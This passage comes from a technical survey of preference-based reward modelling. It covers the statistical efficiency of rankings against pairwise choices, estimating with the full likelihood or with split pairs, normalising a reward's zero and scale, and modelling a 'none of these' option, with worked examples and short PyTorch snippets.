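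By this calculation, ranking three options (1.17) should beat picking the best of five (0.80). *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) compared the two on a simulated highway car and a simulated lunar lander. A simulated annotator answered 25 questions in each of eight runs, and the researchers measured how closely the direction of the estimated reward weights matched that of the true ones. Ranking three options did as well as picking the best of five, and with either three or five options, ranking clearly beat picking the best. The table suggests a larger advantage over best-of-five, but it assumes nearly equal rewards, and the rewards here were not nearly equal because the program picked options to be informative.

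The information in a full ranking of $K$ options grows almost in proportion to $K$. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) proves a similar result for a learner that chooses which options to show in each round. After $T$ rounds with $K$ options each and $d$ features, the reward of the learner's final policy falls short of the best possible by at most about $d/\sqrt{TK}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as $T$ grows. Rankings of eight would therefore need about half as many rounds as rankings of four for the same guarantee. The paper also proves that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about $d/(K\sqrt{T})$, which leaves a factor of $\sqrt{K}$ between the two bounds. Earlier guarantees did not improve with $K$, and some got worse.

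Which options appear together can matter as much as how many. In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, with five options per round for 200 rounds, the shortfall was 0.08 with random sets and 0.04 with sets that the algorithm chose for their uncertainty. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) plan all the questions in advance with a D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of the total information matrix. A hundred answers form 3.9 million sets of four, too many to evaluate at every step, so their algorithm searches a random sample of the sets each time.

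These results depend heavily on the Plackett-Luce model. A proof in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) takes the model to an extreme by putting many copies of A and of B in a single question. Under the model, each A-B pair within the ranking is an independent comparison, so one question provides $K/2$ such comparisons. The paper warns that this saving may be an artefact, since a person is unlikely to judge each copy independently. Real answers are rarely exact copies, but larger sets are more likely to contain near-duplicates.

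### Reading time and tired annotators

If larger questions take longer to answer, they should be compared by information per unit of time rather than per question. Suppose that reading the prompt takes as long as reading $p$ options, and that reading is the only cost. A best-of-$K$ question then yields information at a rate of $(1 - 1/K)/(p + K)$. For $K > 2$, this is higher than the rate for pairs only if $p > K - 2$. Best of four is therefore more efficient than pairs when the prompt takes more than twice as long to read as one option.

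In the story task used by Ziegler and colleagues, people read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and four continuations of 24 tokens each. $p$ was therefore between 1.3 and 2.7, and by the rule four options were about as efficient as two. Their example of a summarisation task has an article of up to 1,000 words and a summary of 100, so $p$ can reach 10. At that value, four is the best set size and gives 29% more information per unit of reading time than pairs.

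For full rankings, the effort of sorting limits how many options to show, since reading time alone would favour ever larger sets. Putting four answers in order can take five comparisons, and nine can take 19, many of which require rereading. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) restricts its theory to small sets because people can hold only so much in mind, and cites advice from 2003 to ask about no more than seven options.

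Tired or overloaded people make noisier choices. If a larger set makes the noise $c$ times as large, the information falls by a factor of $c^2$. A best-of-four question loses its advantage over a single pair if the noise rises by 22%, while a full ranking of four keeps some advantage until the noise nearly doubles.

How much the noise rises is hard to tell from published agreement rates. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, the researchers and the hired labellers agreed on the best of four texts 38% of the time for cheerful stories and 46% for summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 25% by chance. Both rates are for sets of four, and they mix the difficulty of comparing four texts with differences in how people understood the task.

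A team can test whether larger sets make choices noisier by running a pilot study that shows some people pairs and others larger sets, drawn at random from the same answers. The team then fits one reward function with a separate multiplier for each set size, and a smaller multiplier means noisier choices. The same method works within rankings, with separate multipliers for first choices, second choices and later ones. If the multiplier for the last places is close to zero, people ordered the weak answers nearly at random. The analyst can then use only the top two places, which for rankings of four keeps 1.42 of the 1.92 units of information. Logging how long people take requires no extra effort, and *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses these times as a sign of how strong a preference is.

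### Fitting a ranking whole or as pairs

An analyst with rankings of $K$ options can maximise the full Plackett-Luce likelihood, or split each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and maximise the Bradley-Terry likelihood as if somebody had judged each pair separately.

Splitting rankings into pairs gives the right rewards with enough data if the Plackett-Luce model is correct. A Plackett-Luce ranking has the same distribution as a ranking made by sorting the options by their noisy appeal $U_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the Gumbel noise of the multinomial logit. A therefore ranks above C exactly when $U_A > U_C$, which happens with the Bradley-Terry probability regardless of the other options in the set.

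Zhu and colleagues prove that, when the reward is linear in fixed features, the full-likelihood estimator and the one that splits rankings into pairs both converge to the true parameters in every direction the comparisons cover. They also prove that the full-likelihood estimator has the smaller variance in large samples. Their finite-sample bounds seem to favour splitting, because the bound for the full likelihood grows with $K^2$ and the bound for pairs does not, but they attribute this to a loose proof. A policy trained on either estimate can still perform badly.

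They checked the large-sample result in simulations with three random features and between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine options. Both estimates approached the truth as the number of rankings grew. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and the difference was larger for nine options than for four.

When rewards are nearly equal, a ranking of four options carries 1.92 units of information under the full likelihood and 1.80 after splitting. For a ranking of nine, the figures are 6.17 and 5.40, respectively. A team that splits its rankings could make up for the lost information by collecting 6% more rankings of four or 14% more rankings of nine.

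The more serious problem is that software counts the same noise several times if it treats the pairs in a ranking as independent, which makes the error bars too narrow. Suppose answers A, B and C are equally good. A ranks above C with probability 1/2, but if A ranks above B, that probability rises to 2/3, because noise probably raised A's score. If B also ranks above C, A is certain to rank above C.

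The correct variance, which Zhu and colleagues give, has a "sandwich" form:

$$V = H^{-1} J H^{-1} .$$

Here $H$ is the expected curvature of the pairwise loss per ranking, and $J$ is the covariance of the gradient summed over all the pairs from one ranking. The naive variance is $H^{-1}$, which would be correct if $J$ equalled $H$. With nearly equal rewards, $J$ is $(K+1)/3$ times $H$, so the naive standard errors are too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(K+1)/3}$. When the analyst splits a best-of-$K$ choice into pairs, with the winner against each of the other options, $J$ is $K/2$ times $H$ instead.

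| Options | Multiply the naive standard error by: full ranking split into all pairs | Multiply the naive standard error by: winner against each other option |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 1.63 | 1.87 |
| 9 | 1.83 | 2.12 |

These formulas hold only near equality and aren't needed in practice. Many statistics packages can compute the sandwich if the user marks which pairs came from the same record, usually through an option called "clustered" standard errors. Another way is the bootstrap, which refits the model many times on random samples of whole records. The full likelihood needs no such correction if the model is right.

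In practice, splitting does not always do worse than the full likelihood. In the five-option simulation of Lee and colleagues, splitting left a shortfall of 0.02, compared with 0.04 for the full likelihood. This does not contradict the theory about variance, because their algorithm also uses the fitted model to decide which options to show next. With the full likelihood, that step requires approximating an average over possible rankings, and they attribute the difference to this approximation. They also update the estimate after every round with a rule that takes little computation, instead of maximising the likelihood.

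Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, compared the two on rankings from a vision-language model, an AI system that takes both images and text. The model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked pictures of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to finishing its task. They trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained a policy on the reward. Each training round had four questions, whether these were pairs or rankings of three, four or five pictures. The table gives the success rate, averaged over five runs.

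| Task | Pairs | Rankings of 3, 4, 5 split into pairs | Rankings of 3, 4, 5 with the full likelihood | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 89 | 83, 84, 89 | 74, 86, 81 | 86 |
| Close a door | 39 | 44, 52, 47 | 40, 48, 54 | 100 |
| Press a button | 38 | 36, 45, 7 | 22, 41, 26 | 88 |

The largest gap between the two ways of fitting was on the button task with rankings of five, 26% against 7%. Katkuri and colleagues treat this gap as evidence for the full likelihood, but its p-value was 0.405 after correction for multiple comparisons, so chance could easily explain it. No set size was best on all three tasks. Rankings of five had no consistent advantage over pairs, even though each should carry about five times as much information as a pair.

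The drawer task left no room for improvement, since pairs already did as well as the true reward. The door task left plenty of room, but results varied so much between runs that the standard errors were 13 to 22 percentage points. The model may also rank five pictures less reliably than it compares two. Vision-language models can confuse similar pictures, even though they don't tire as people do.

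For sets of up to nine options, the choice of estimator is unlikely to decide whether a reward model works. The full likelihood is the better default because it uses the data more efficiently and gives correct standard errors without extra work.

### Keeping a prompt's pairs together

The best-known case of splitting is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers saw four to nine answers to a prompt, rated each from 1 to 7 and then ranked them all. The stated reason for the large sets was to collect comparisons faster. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts.

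At first the researchers split the rankings into pairs and shuffled them into one dataset. The reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Each answer in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so up to eight separate updates used the same text. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace this kind of overfitting to comparisons that occur only once or a few times, which push the estimated gap between two answers towards infinity even when the worse answer won by luck.

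OpenAI's solution was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together in one batch and average their losses:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}} ,$$

where the sum runs over every pair in the ranking, with $w$ for the higher answer and $l$ for the lower. The reward model overfitted less and predicted held-out comparisons much better. Training also became cheaper. Nine answers need nine passes through the network, whereas scoring 36 separate pairs takes 72. The full likelihood has both advantages automatically, since it also needs all the answers at once.

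Averaging over pairs gives every prompt the same total weight, even when set sizes differ. With nearly equal rewards, however, the estimate is most accurate if a ranking of nine options gets three times the total weight of a ranking of four. Adding up the pairs gives the ranking of nine too much weight, six times that of the ranking of four. The full likelihood weights the rankings correctly without any adjustment.

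OpenAI also encouraged labellers to declare ties between similar answers, and then dropped the tied pairs from training. This can make the estimated gaps between rewards too large. Suppose people call a tie whenever the noisy appeal of two answers differs by less than 0.5. If the true gap is 1, about a fifth of the comparisons end in a tie, and the estimate from the rest is 1.23.

### When splitting is biased

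Splitting a best-of-$K$ choice into pairs relies on the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If near-duplicate options violate IIA, the resulting pairs no longer reflect which answer people would choose if shown only those two.

Even when the choice model is right, a team can introduce bias by keeping only some of the pairs. To avoid this, the chance of keeping a pair has to be the same whichever of the two answers won. Keeping only the top and bottom of a noisy ranking violates this condition. According to *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), many academic studies score several answers with a reward model and keep only the highest and the lowest. A team can meet the condition by keeping every pair or by matching the winner with one rejected answer drawn at random.

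The basil answers show how large the effect can be. The true gap between A and C is 2.5. Suppose people rank the three answers according to Plackett-Luce and the team keeps only some of the resulting pairs. The log-odds of A over C among the kept pairs are then as follows.

| Pairs kept | Implied gap between A and C |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 2.50 |
| First place against each other place | 2.50 |
| First place against last place | 3.61 |
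| Neighbouring places only | 1.78 |
| Two unordered favourites, each against the third answer | 3.14 |

Comparing only the first- and last-ranked answers exaggerates the estimated reward gap between strong and weak answers, because a strong answer that loses to a weak one usually isn't ranked last, so many of these upsets are discarded. Comparing only answers that are next to each other in the ranking shrinks the estimated gap, because it discards many of the strong answers' clear wins.

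Picking the rejected answer by its current score can be even worse. Engineers may want to pair each winner with the highest-scoring rejected answer, since hard comparisons seem more useful for training. Suppose the current reward model scores A above B and B above C. If a person chooses A, the kept pair is "A over B". If they choose B, it is "B over A", and if they choose C, it is "C over A". C therefore appears in the data only when it wins. Although C is the worst of the three answers and people choose it less than 6% of the time, maximum likelihood with a separate reward for each answer would push C's reward towards infinity.

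## Fixing the zero and the scale of the reward

Choices leave the zero of the reward undetermined, and when people compare only answers to the same prompt, every prompt has a free zero of its own. Take any reward function $r(x, y)$ and add to it a function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone. All the options in a record answer the same prompt, so they all gain the same amount, and

$$\frac{e^{r(x, y_i) + f(x)}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{r(x, y_j) + f(x)}} = \frac{e^{f(x)}\, e^{r(x, y_i)}}{e^{f(x)} \sum_{j \in C} e^{r(x, y_j)}} = P(i \mid C).$$

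The same cancellation happens in every factor of a ranking's probability, so the two reward functions have the same likelihood on any dataset, however large. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls such functions equivalent.

If the noise has a fixed size and the choice sets connect the answers to each prompt, the choice probabilities determine the reward up to one constant per prompt. Two rewards $r$ and $r'$ that give the same choice probabilities give the same log-odds between any two answers to a prompt, and hence the same difference in reward between those answers. So $r' - r$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. A dataset with 33,000 prompts therefore leaves 33,000 constants undetermined.

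Enough records that mix prompts would reduce these constants to a single one for the whole dataset. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a comparison doesn't need a shared prompt, and Zhu and colleagues say in a footnote that their results extend to this case. For example, an annotator could choose between the basil answer and the one about the South African president by picking the one that serves its asker better. But it is hard to know what people would be judging, since they might prefer a mediocre answer to an urgent question over an excellent answer to a trivial one.

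### What a network does with the free constant

A neural reward model outputs a number for every answer, so training always leaves the constants at some value. The simplest case is a bias term in the last layer, which adds the same amount to every reward. Its gradient is zero for every record, so the bias keeps its initial value unless weight decay shrinks it.

The part of the reward that varies by prompt is a side effect of fitting the gaps between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a network has learned to add 0.01 to the reward per word because people prefer longer answers. Two answers about basil with 20 and 40 words get 0.2 and 0.4. Two answers to a request for an essay, with 400 and 420 words, get 4.0 and 4.2. The choices support the gap of 0.2 within each prompt, but nothing in the data supports the difference of 3.8 between the prompts. A network that measured length relative to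 a typical answer to the same prompt would fit every choice just as well without this difference.

Regularisation can also fix the constant. A ridge penalty on the rewards makes them sum to zero, because shifting them all by the same amount doesn't change the likelihood, and their sum of squares is smallest when their mean is zero. This is why the penalised rewards for options a, b and c summed to zero. Penalties on the weights of a deep network don't give such a simple result.

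### The unit of reward is the noise

The scale has a similar problem. Let the noise have an adjustable size $\sigma$, so that the appeal of an option is $U_i = r_i + \sigma \varepsilon_i$. Dividing every appeal by $\sigma$ does not change which option comes out on top, so

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{e^{r_i/\sigma}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{r_j/\sigma}} .$$

Choices determine only the ratio $r/\sigma$. The usual formula sets $\sigma = 1$, so van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) interpret their rewards in units of the noise scale in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. A reward gap of 1 is about 0.78 standard deviations of the noise in one option's appeal.

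Suppose Ana and Ben assign the same rewards to the three basil answers, 2, 1 and −0.5, but Ben reads in a hurry and his noise is twice as large as Ana's.

| Annotator | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C | Estimated gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.690 | 0.254 | 0.057 | 2.50 |
| Ben, $\sigma = 2$ | 0.528 | 0.320 | 0.151 | 1.25 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 0.609 | 0.287 | 0.104 | 1.77 |

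A careful annotator who thought the answers differed only half as much would choose exactly as Ben does. If Ben labels all the programming prompts and Ana all the gardening ones, the fitted rewards for programming answers will be too close together, and later training will push the policy less strongly on programming prompts. Assigning prompts to annotators at random avoids this.

An analyst who knows which annotator produced each record can fit one reward function with a separate multiplier for each annotator, just as for different set sizes. One multiplier must be fixed at 1, because doubling all the rewards and halving all the multipliers leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. This method assumes that the annotators have the same tastes and differ only in consistency.

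In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, two groups of labellers agreed among themselves at different rates: 72.6% for those who produced the training data and 77.3% for a separate group. If every pair had the same reward gap and people chose independently, these rates would imply gaps of 1.63 and 1.90. The second group's reward scale would appear 16% larger, although the groups may have seen different material.

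Disagreement between people shrinks reward gaps in the same way as inconsistency within one person. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained one Bradley-Terry model on the share of annotators who preferred each answer and another on the majority's choice. The model trained on shares had smaller reward gaps. Majority votes stretch the scale. With three independent annotators and a true gap of 1, the better answer wins the vote 82% of the time, which a Bradley-Terry model would fit as a gap of 1.53. A team that merges single judgements with majority votes is therefore combining data on two different reward scales.

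### Conventions for the zero and the scale

An analyst can apply most normalisations after fitting, by subtracting a number from the rewards or dividing them by one.

Making the rewards sum to zero treats all options alike:

$$\tilde r(x, y_i) = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} r(x, y_j) .$$

Making the rewards sum to zero suits a fixed list, such as a ranking of language models, where a positive reward means better than the average entry. It is less suitable for free text, which has no complete list of options. The centred reward of A is 0.5 when the set contains only A and B, and adding C raises it to 1.17. Zhu and colleagues instead require the parameters of a linear reward to sum to zero, which is the same as making the rewards sum to zero only if each option has its own parameter. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) centres the rewards within each preference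 pair because it passes them through a sigmoid, whose output is often close to 0 or 1 without centring.

Setting one reference option $y_0$ to zero gives

$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) - r(x, y_0) .$$

Each reward is now the log-odds that a person would choose the answer over the reference. This works well when every prompt has a natural baseline, such as the current product's answer or a standard refusal. Zeng and colleagues note that knowing the reward of one reference option makes the maximum likelihood reward unique. The reference should appear in many records, since any error in its reward carries over to all the others. "None of these" can also serve as the reference if annotators could choose it.

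The InstructGPT researchers took human-written answers as their baseline. Before reinforcement learning, they adjusted the bias of the reward model so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average reward of zero:

$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) - \mathbb{E}_{(x', y') \sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[r(x', y')\big] .$$

A reward of 0 then means "as good as a typical demonstration", but only on average over prompts. The correction is the same number for every prompt, so it doesn't change the differences between the prompts' constants.

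Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale as well. They computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the reward over prompts from the task and answers from the original language model, and used

$$\tilde r(x, y) = \frac{r(x, y) - \mu}{s} .$$

They retrained the reward model up to 19 times while the policy was learning, and wanted the reward scale to stay consistent. The drawback is that the rewards are no longer in units of choice noise, so they have to be multiplied by $s$ again to recover choice probabilities.

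A penalty can keep the rewards centred during training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, with $y^+$ for the chosen answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one. Written as a loss, this is

$$\text{loss}(r) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-))}} + \eta\, \big(r(x, y^+) + r(x, y^-)\big)^2\Big] .$$

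The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would drive the rewards away from zero. The weight $\eta$ should be small. For one pair, the penalty can vanish without affecting the gap. But if the same prompt has pairs A–B, A–C and B–C, all three sums are zero only when all three rewards are zero, so a large $\eta$ would squeeze the gaps. For larger choice sets, the natural extension is to penalise the squared mean over the options shown. It takes three more lines in the PyTorch program for the multinomial logit:

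```python
total = reward.masked_fill(~shown, 0.0).sum(dim=1)
centre = total / shown.sum(dim=1)
loss = loss + eta * (centre ** 2).mean()
```

The table applies the conventions to the basil answers, assuming that demonstrations have a mean reward of 1.2 and that answers from the original language model have a mean reward of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Convention | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
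| As fitted | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Sum to zero | 1.17 | 0.17 | −1.33 |
| C as the reference | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Demonstrations average zero | 0.80 | −0.20 | −1.70 |
| Mean zero, variance one | 1.00 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

### What the convention changes later

Shifts do not affect the usual way of training a policy, which penalises divergence from a reference model $\rho$. For one prompt, the policy $\pi$ maximises

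$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \Big[ r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} \Big] .$$

Adding $f(x)$ to the reward adds $f(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = f(x)$ to the objective. Every policy gains this amount, so the best policy stays the same. The explicit solution, which Rafailov and colleagues also give, confirms this:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta} .$$

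A shift in the reward multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels. We can therefore also normalise the reward by subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$. The denominator then equals 1, and the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\rho)$.

A badly placed zero can make the best policy harder to reach, although it does not change which policy is best. Training estimates the direction of improvement from a sample of answers, weighting each by its reward. The effect of a constant added to every reward averages out over all possible answers but not within a small sample. If the rewards of a prompt's answers differ by about 1 and the constant is 50, most of the estimate is noise. Rafailov and colleagues warn that this can make training unstable and describe two remedies, which are to subtract either a learned estimate of the prompt's value or the reward of a human-written answer.

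The scale does affect the best policy, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Suppose the reference model gives the three basil answers equal probability and $\beta = 1$. A policy trained on Ana's rewards then produces A 69% of the time, while one trained on Ben's rewards produces it 53% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 for Ben's rewards would give the same policy as Ana's. A value of $\beta$ that worked for one reward model therefore can't be relied on to work for the next unless both have the same scale.

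Dividing the rewards by their overall standard deviation $s$, as Ziegler and colleagues did, doesn't fully fix the scale. The variance over many prompts is the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' mean rewards, which depends on the arbitrary constants. If the within-prompt variance is 1 and the prompt means have a variance of 4, then $s = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. A second reward model with the same gaps but no spread in the means has $s = 1$. Both fit the choices equally well, but after normalisation the second model's gaps are 2.24 times the first's, so the two models give different policies at the same $\beta$. Centring the rewards within each prompt before computing $s$ removes the effect of the constants.

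Which answers pass a fixed acceptance threshold depends on where the zero is set. Suppose an application shows only answers with a reward above 0. In the table, B passes under most conventions but fails when the average reward of the demonstrations is set to zero. Subtracting 3 from the reward of every answer about basil would block all three answers without changing the probability of any recorded choice. If a reference option sets the zero for each prompt, an answer passes when people would choose it over the reference more often than not.

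Comparisons across prompts have the same weakness, since shifting the reward by $f(x)$ changes the gap between answers to prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$ by $f(x_1) - f(x_2)$. A team that keeps the top tenth of a mixed dataset by reward may mostly be selecting prompts with high constants. Keeping the best answer to each prompt is safe, and so is comparing the average rewards of two policies on the same prompts, because the constants cancel. But a low average reward on medical questions does not show that a policy is bad at medicine.

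Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the median and minimum of several models' rewards are meaningless if the models have different additive constants. In the example below, models 1 and 2 prefer A by 1 point and model 3 prefers B by 1 point. The right-hand columns add 5 to model 2's rewards and 2 to model 3's.

| | A | B | A, shifted | B, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
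| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| Median | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After the shifts, B has the higher median, even though two of the three models still score A higher. The gap between the means stays at 0.33 because the average shift is the same for both answers to the prompt. The plain mean is therefore safe for choosing between answers to one prompt, but not for thresholds or comparisons across prompts.

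Differences in scale distort the mean of several reward models, since a model with gaps between rewards twice as large has twice the influence. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines up to 29 reward functions, first standardising each one using a separate part of the data. It then estimates from a person's pairwise choices how much weight that person gives to each reward. The weights and the noise level enter the likelihood only as a ratio, so the method constrains the weights to sum to one. In simulations that followed the paper's model, 90% intervals for the ratio contained the true value 88.9% of the time with only 10 choices.

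Correctly normalising reward models does not make their average trustworthy. Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of five reward models gave better results than single models, but that policies still exploited errors that all five shared. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that enlarging a group of reward models with a common bias leads to the policy that is best for the biased average.

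### When the noise differs between answers

Some answers divide people more than others, and a reward model can try to learn this. Fang and colleagues give each answer a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, with normal noise, so that

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Adding a constant to both means changes nothing, as before. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number now changes nothing either, because the model no longer fixes the size of the noise. When all comparisons are within prompts, both numbers can differ from prompt to prompt.

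The proposed solution is to add absolute judgements. For each answer, two labels record whether its appeal exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$, for example "acceptable" and "excellent". Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of exceeding them, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then $r - \tau_k = s z_k$ for each threshold, and solving the two equations gives

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1 .$$

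With the thresholds at 0 and 1, if 93.3% of people find an answer acceptable and 69.1% find it excellent, then $z_1 = 1.5$ and $z_2 = 0.5$, so $r = 1.5$ and $s = 1$. Another answer that 77.3% find acceptable and 59.9% find excellent has the same mean of 1.5 but a standard deviation of 2. People would choose each of these two answers half the time, so a direct comparison would not show that the second is more divisive. One threshold would not fix the scale, because multiplying every distance $r - \tau_1$ and every $s$ by the same factor would not change the probabilities of the threshold labels or the choices.

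Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets in which annotators disagreed. The table shows the RewardBench accuracy of reward models built on Llama-3.2-3B, with a range across the three sources of anchor labels.

| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Learned variance, no anchors | Learned variance, two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |

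Anchored models did not always score higher on PPE-P, a second benchmark. After training on MultiPref, the version with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, while plain Bradley-Terry scored 59.3%.

These gains are weak evidence that fixing the scale improves accuracy. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from large language models acting as judges, and none of the baselines received that information. Shifting or stretching the rewards also can't change which of two answers to a prompt ranks higher. A simulation gives better evidence for identification, since only the version with anchors recovered both the true means and the true variances. The source of the labels also matters for the zero. If the external reward model was itself fitted to choices within prompts, its arbitrary constants affect which answers pass the thresholds.

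### Choices made in sequence

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the actions of an agent that moves through a series of states, such as a driver or a doctor. A state $s$ corresponds to a prompt and an action $a$ to an option, but the agent also considers where each action leads. Van der Laan and colleagues show that two rewards explain the same behaviour exactly when they differ by

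$$c(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[c(s') \mid a, s],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, and $c$ is any function of the state. With $\gamma = 0$ this is the familiar shift $f(x)$. With $\gamma > 0$ the second term depends on the action, so even the gaps between the rewards of actions in the same state are undetermined. One could, for example, add 5 to the reward of every action taken in a certain room and charge $5\gamma$ for every action that leads there. The bonus and the charge cancel.

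The normalisation they use covers several of the earlier conventions in one formula. It fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen distribution $\nu$ over actions:

$$\sum_a \nu(a \mid s)\, r(s, a) = g(s) .$$

With $g = 0$, putting all the weight on one action sets its reward to zero, making it the reference option, while equal weights make the rewards sum to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses the same formula and shows how to recover the normalised reward by estimating how often the agent takes each action and then solving a linear equation. An earlier method relies on a single reference action. In the paper's experiments, the new method was more stable than the earlier one when that action was rare or there were many actions.

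We can compare two policies in the environment where the data came from without normalising the reward, because the ambiguity shifts both values equally. Using the reward in a new environment requires a normalisation. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers observed on a closed test track and a policy meant for city streets. Suppose turning left leads to the room with the bonus 90% of the time in the old environment and 50% of the time in the new one. The recovered reward still subtracts $4.5\gamma$ for turning left, but the expected bonus is now only $2.5\gamma$, so the new policy wrongly avoids left turns.

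The choice of $\nu$ and $g$ is then a substantive assumption about the agent that cannot be tested using its recorded actions. Outside data can sometimes supply the value of $g$. For medical decisions, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests setting $g(s)$ to the average outcome of patients in state $s$ under standard care.

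## Letting people answer "none of these"

Picking the best of three terrible answers looks the same in the data as picking the best of three excellent ones. A "none of these" button lets annotators distinguish the two cases. It also sets a zero point for the rewards of each prompt's answers, which choices among those answers cannot do. Economists call this extra choice the outside option. Campbell and Erdem (2018), writing about choice surveys in health care, consider it necessary for predicting how many people would take up a new treatment, since people can decline treatment in real life.

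In the multinomial logit, "none of these" is one more option with its own reward and its own Gumbel noise. The analyst can use it as the reference option and set its reward to 0. Its term in the denominator is then $e^0 = 1$, and

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{1 + \sum_{j \in C} e^{r_j}}, \qquad P(\text{none} \mid C) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \in C} e^{r_j}},$$

where the sums run over the real answers. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

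$$r_i = \log \frac{P(i \mid C)}{P(\text{none} \mid C)} .$$

When people can answer "none of these", the reward of an answer is the log-odds that a person chooses it over rejecting all the options. Suppose 50% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 20% reject both. Then $r_A = \log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92$ and $r_B = \log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41$. If the shares were 5%, 3% and 92%, the gap between A and B would still be 0.51, but the rewards would be −2.91 and −3.42. If people had to choose A or B, 62.5% would pick A in both cases.

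Rho and Lee fit a reward model with this formula. Their log-likelihood is the usual one with 1 added to each record's sum of exponentials, and the chosen option's reward is 0 if the person chose "none". A choice set can therefore contain a single answer, marked thumbs up or thumbs down. Such a record is useless in a forced-choice model, but here it can be used as in ordinary logistic regression.

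The PyTorch program for the multinomial logit needs one more column, added after the line that masks the empty cells:

```python
# could_reject: True where "none of these" was on offer
# choice: 0 now means "none", and the answers count from 1
none = torch.zeros_like(reward[:, :1])
none = none.masked_fill(~could_reject[:, None], float("-inf"))
reward = torch.cat([none, reward], dim=1)
```

The mask lets a team keep its old forced-choice records, which still help estimate the gaps between answers. Only the records with a "none" button affect where the rewards' zero point lies. In those records, the gradient for the bias in the network's last layer is the predicted probability of "none", minus 1 if the person rejected everything. Training therefore raises all the rewards together when the model predicts too many rejections. If nobody ever chooses "none", the rewards rise without limit.

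### What a reward of zero means

People reject an answer when it falls short of some standard. Rho and Lee describe this standard as a threshold $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt. They expect it to be high for a factual question that demands precision and lower for a creative prompt, where small errors matter less. The model estimates only the difference between an answer's appeal and this threshold, so a mediocre limerick can have a reward of 1 while a much more careful answer about drug doses has a reward of −1.

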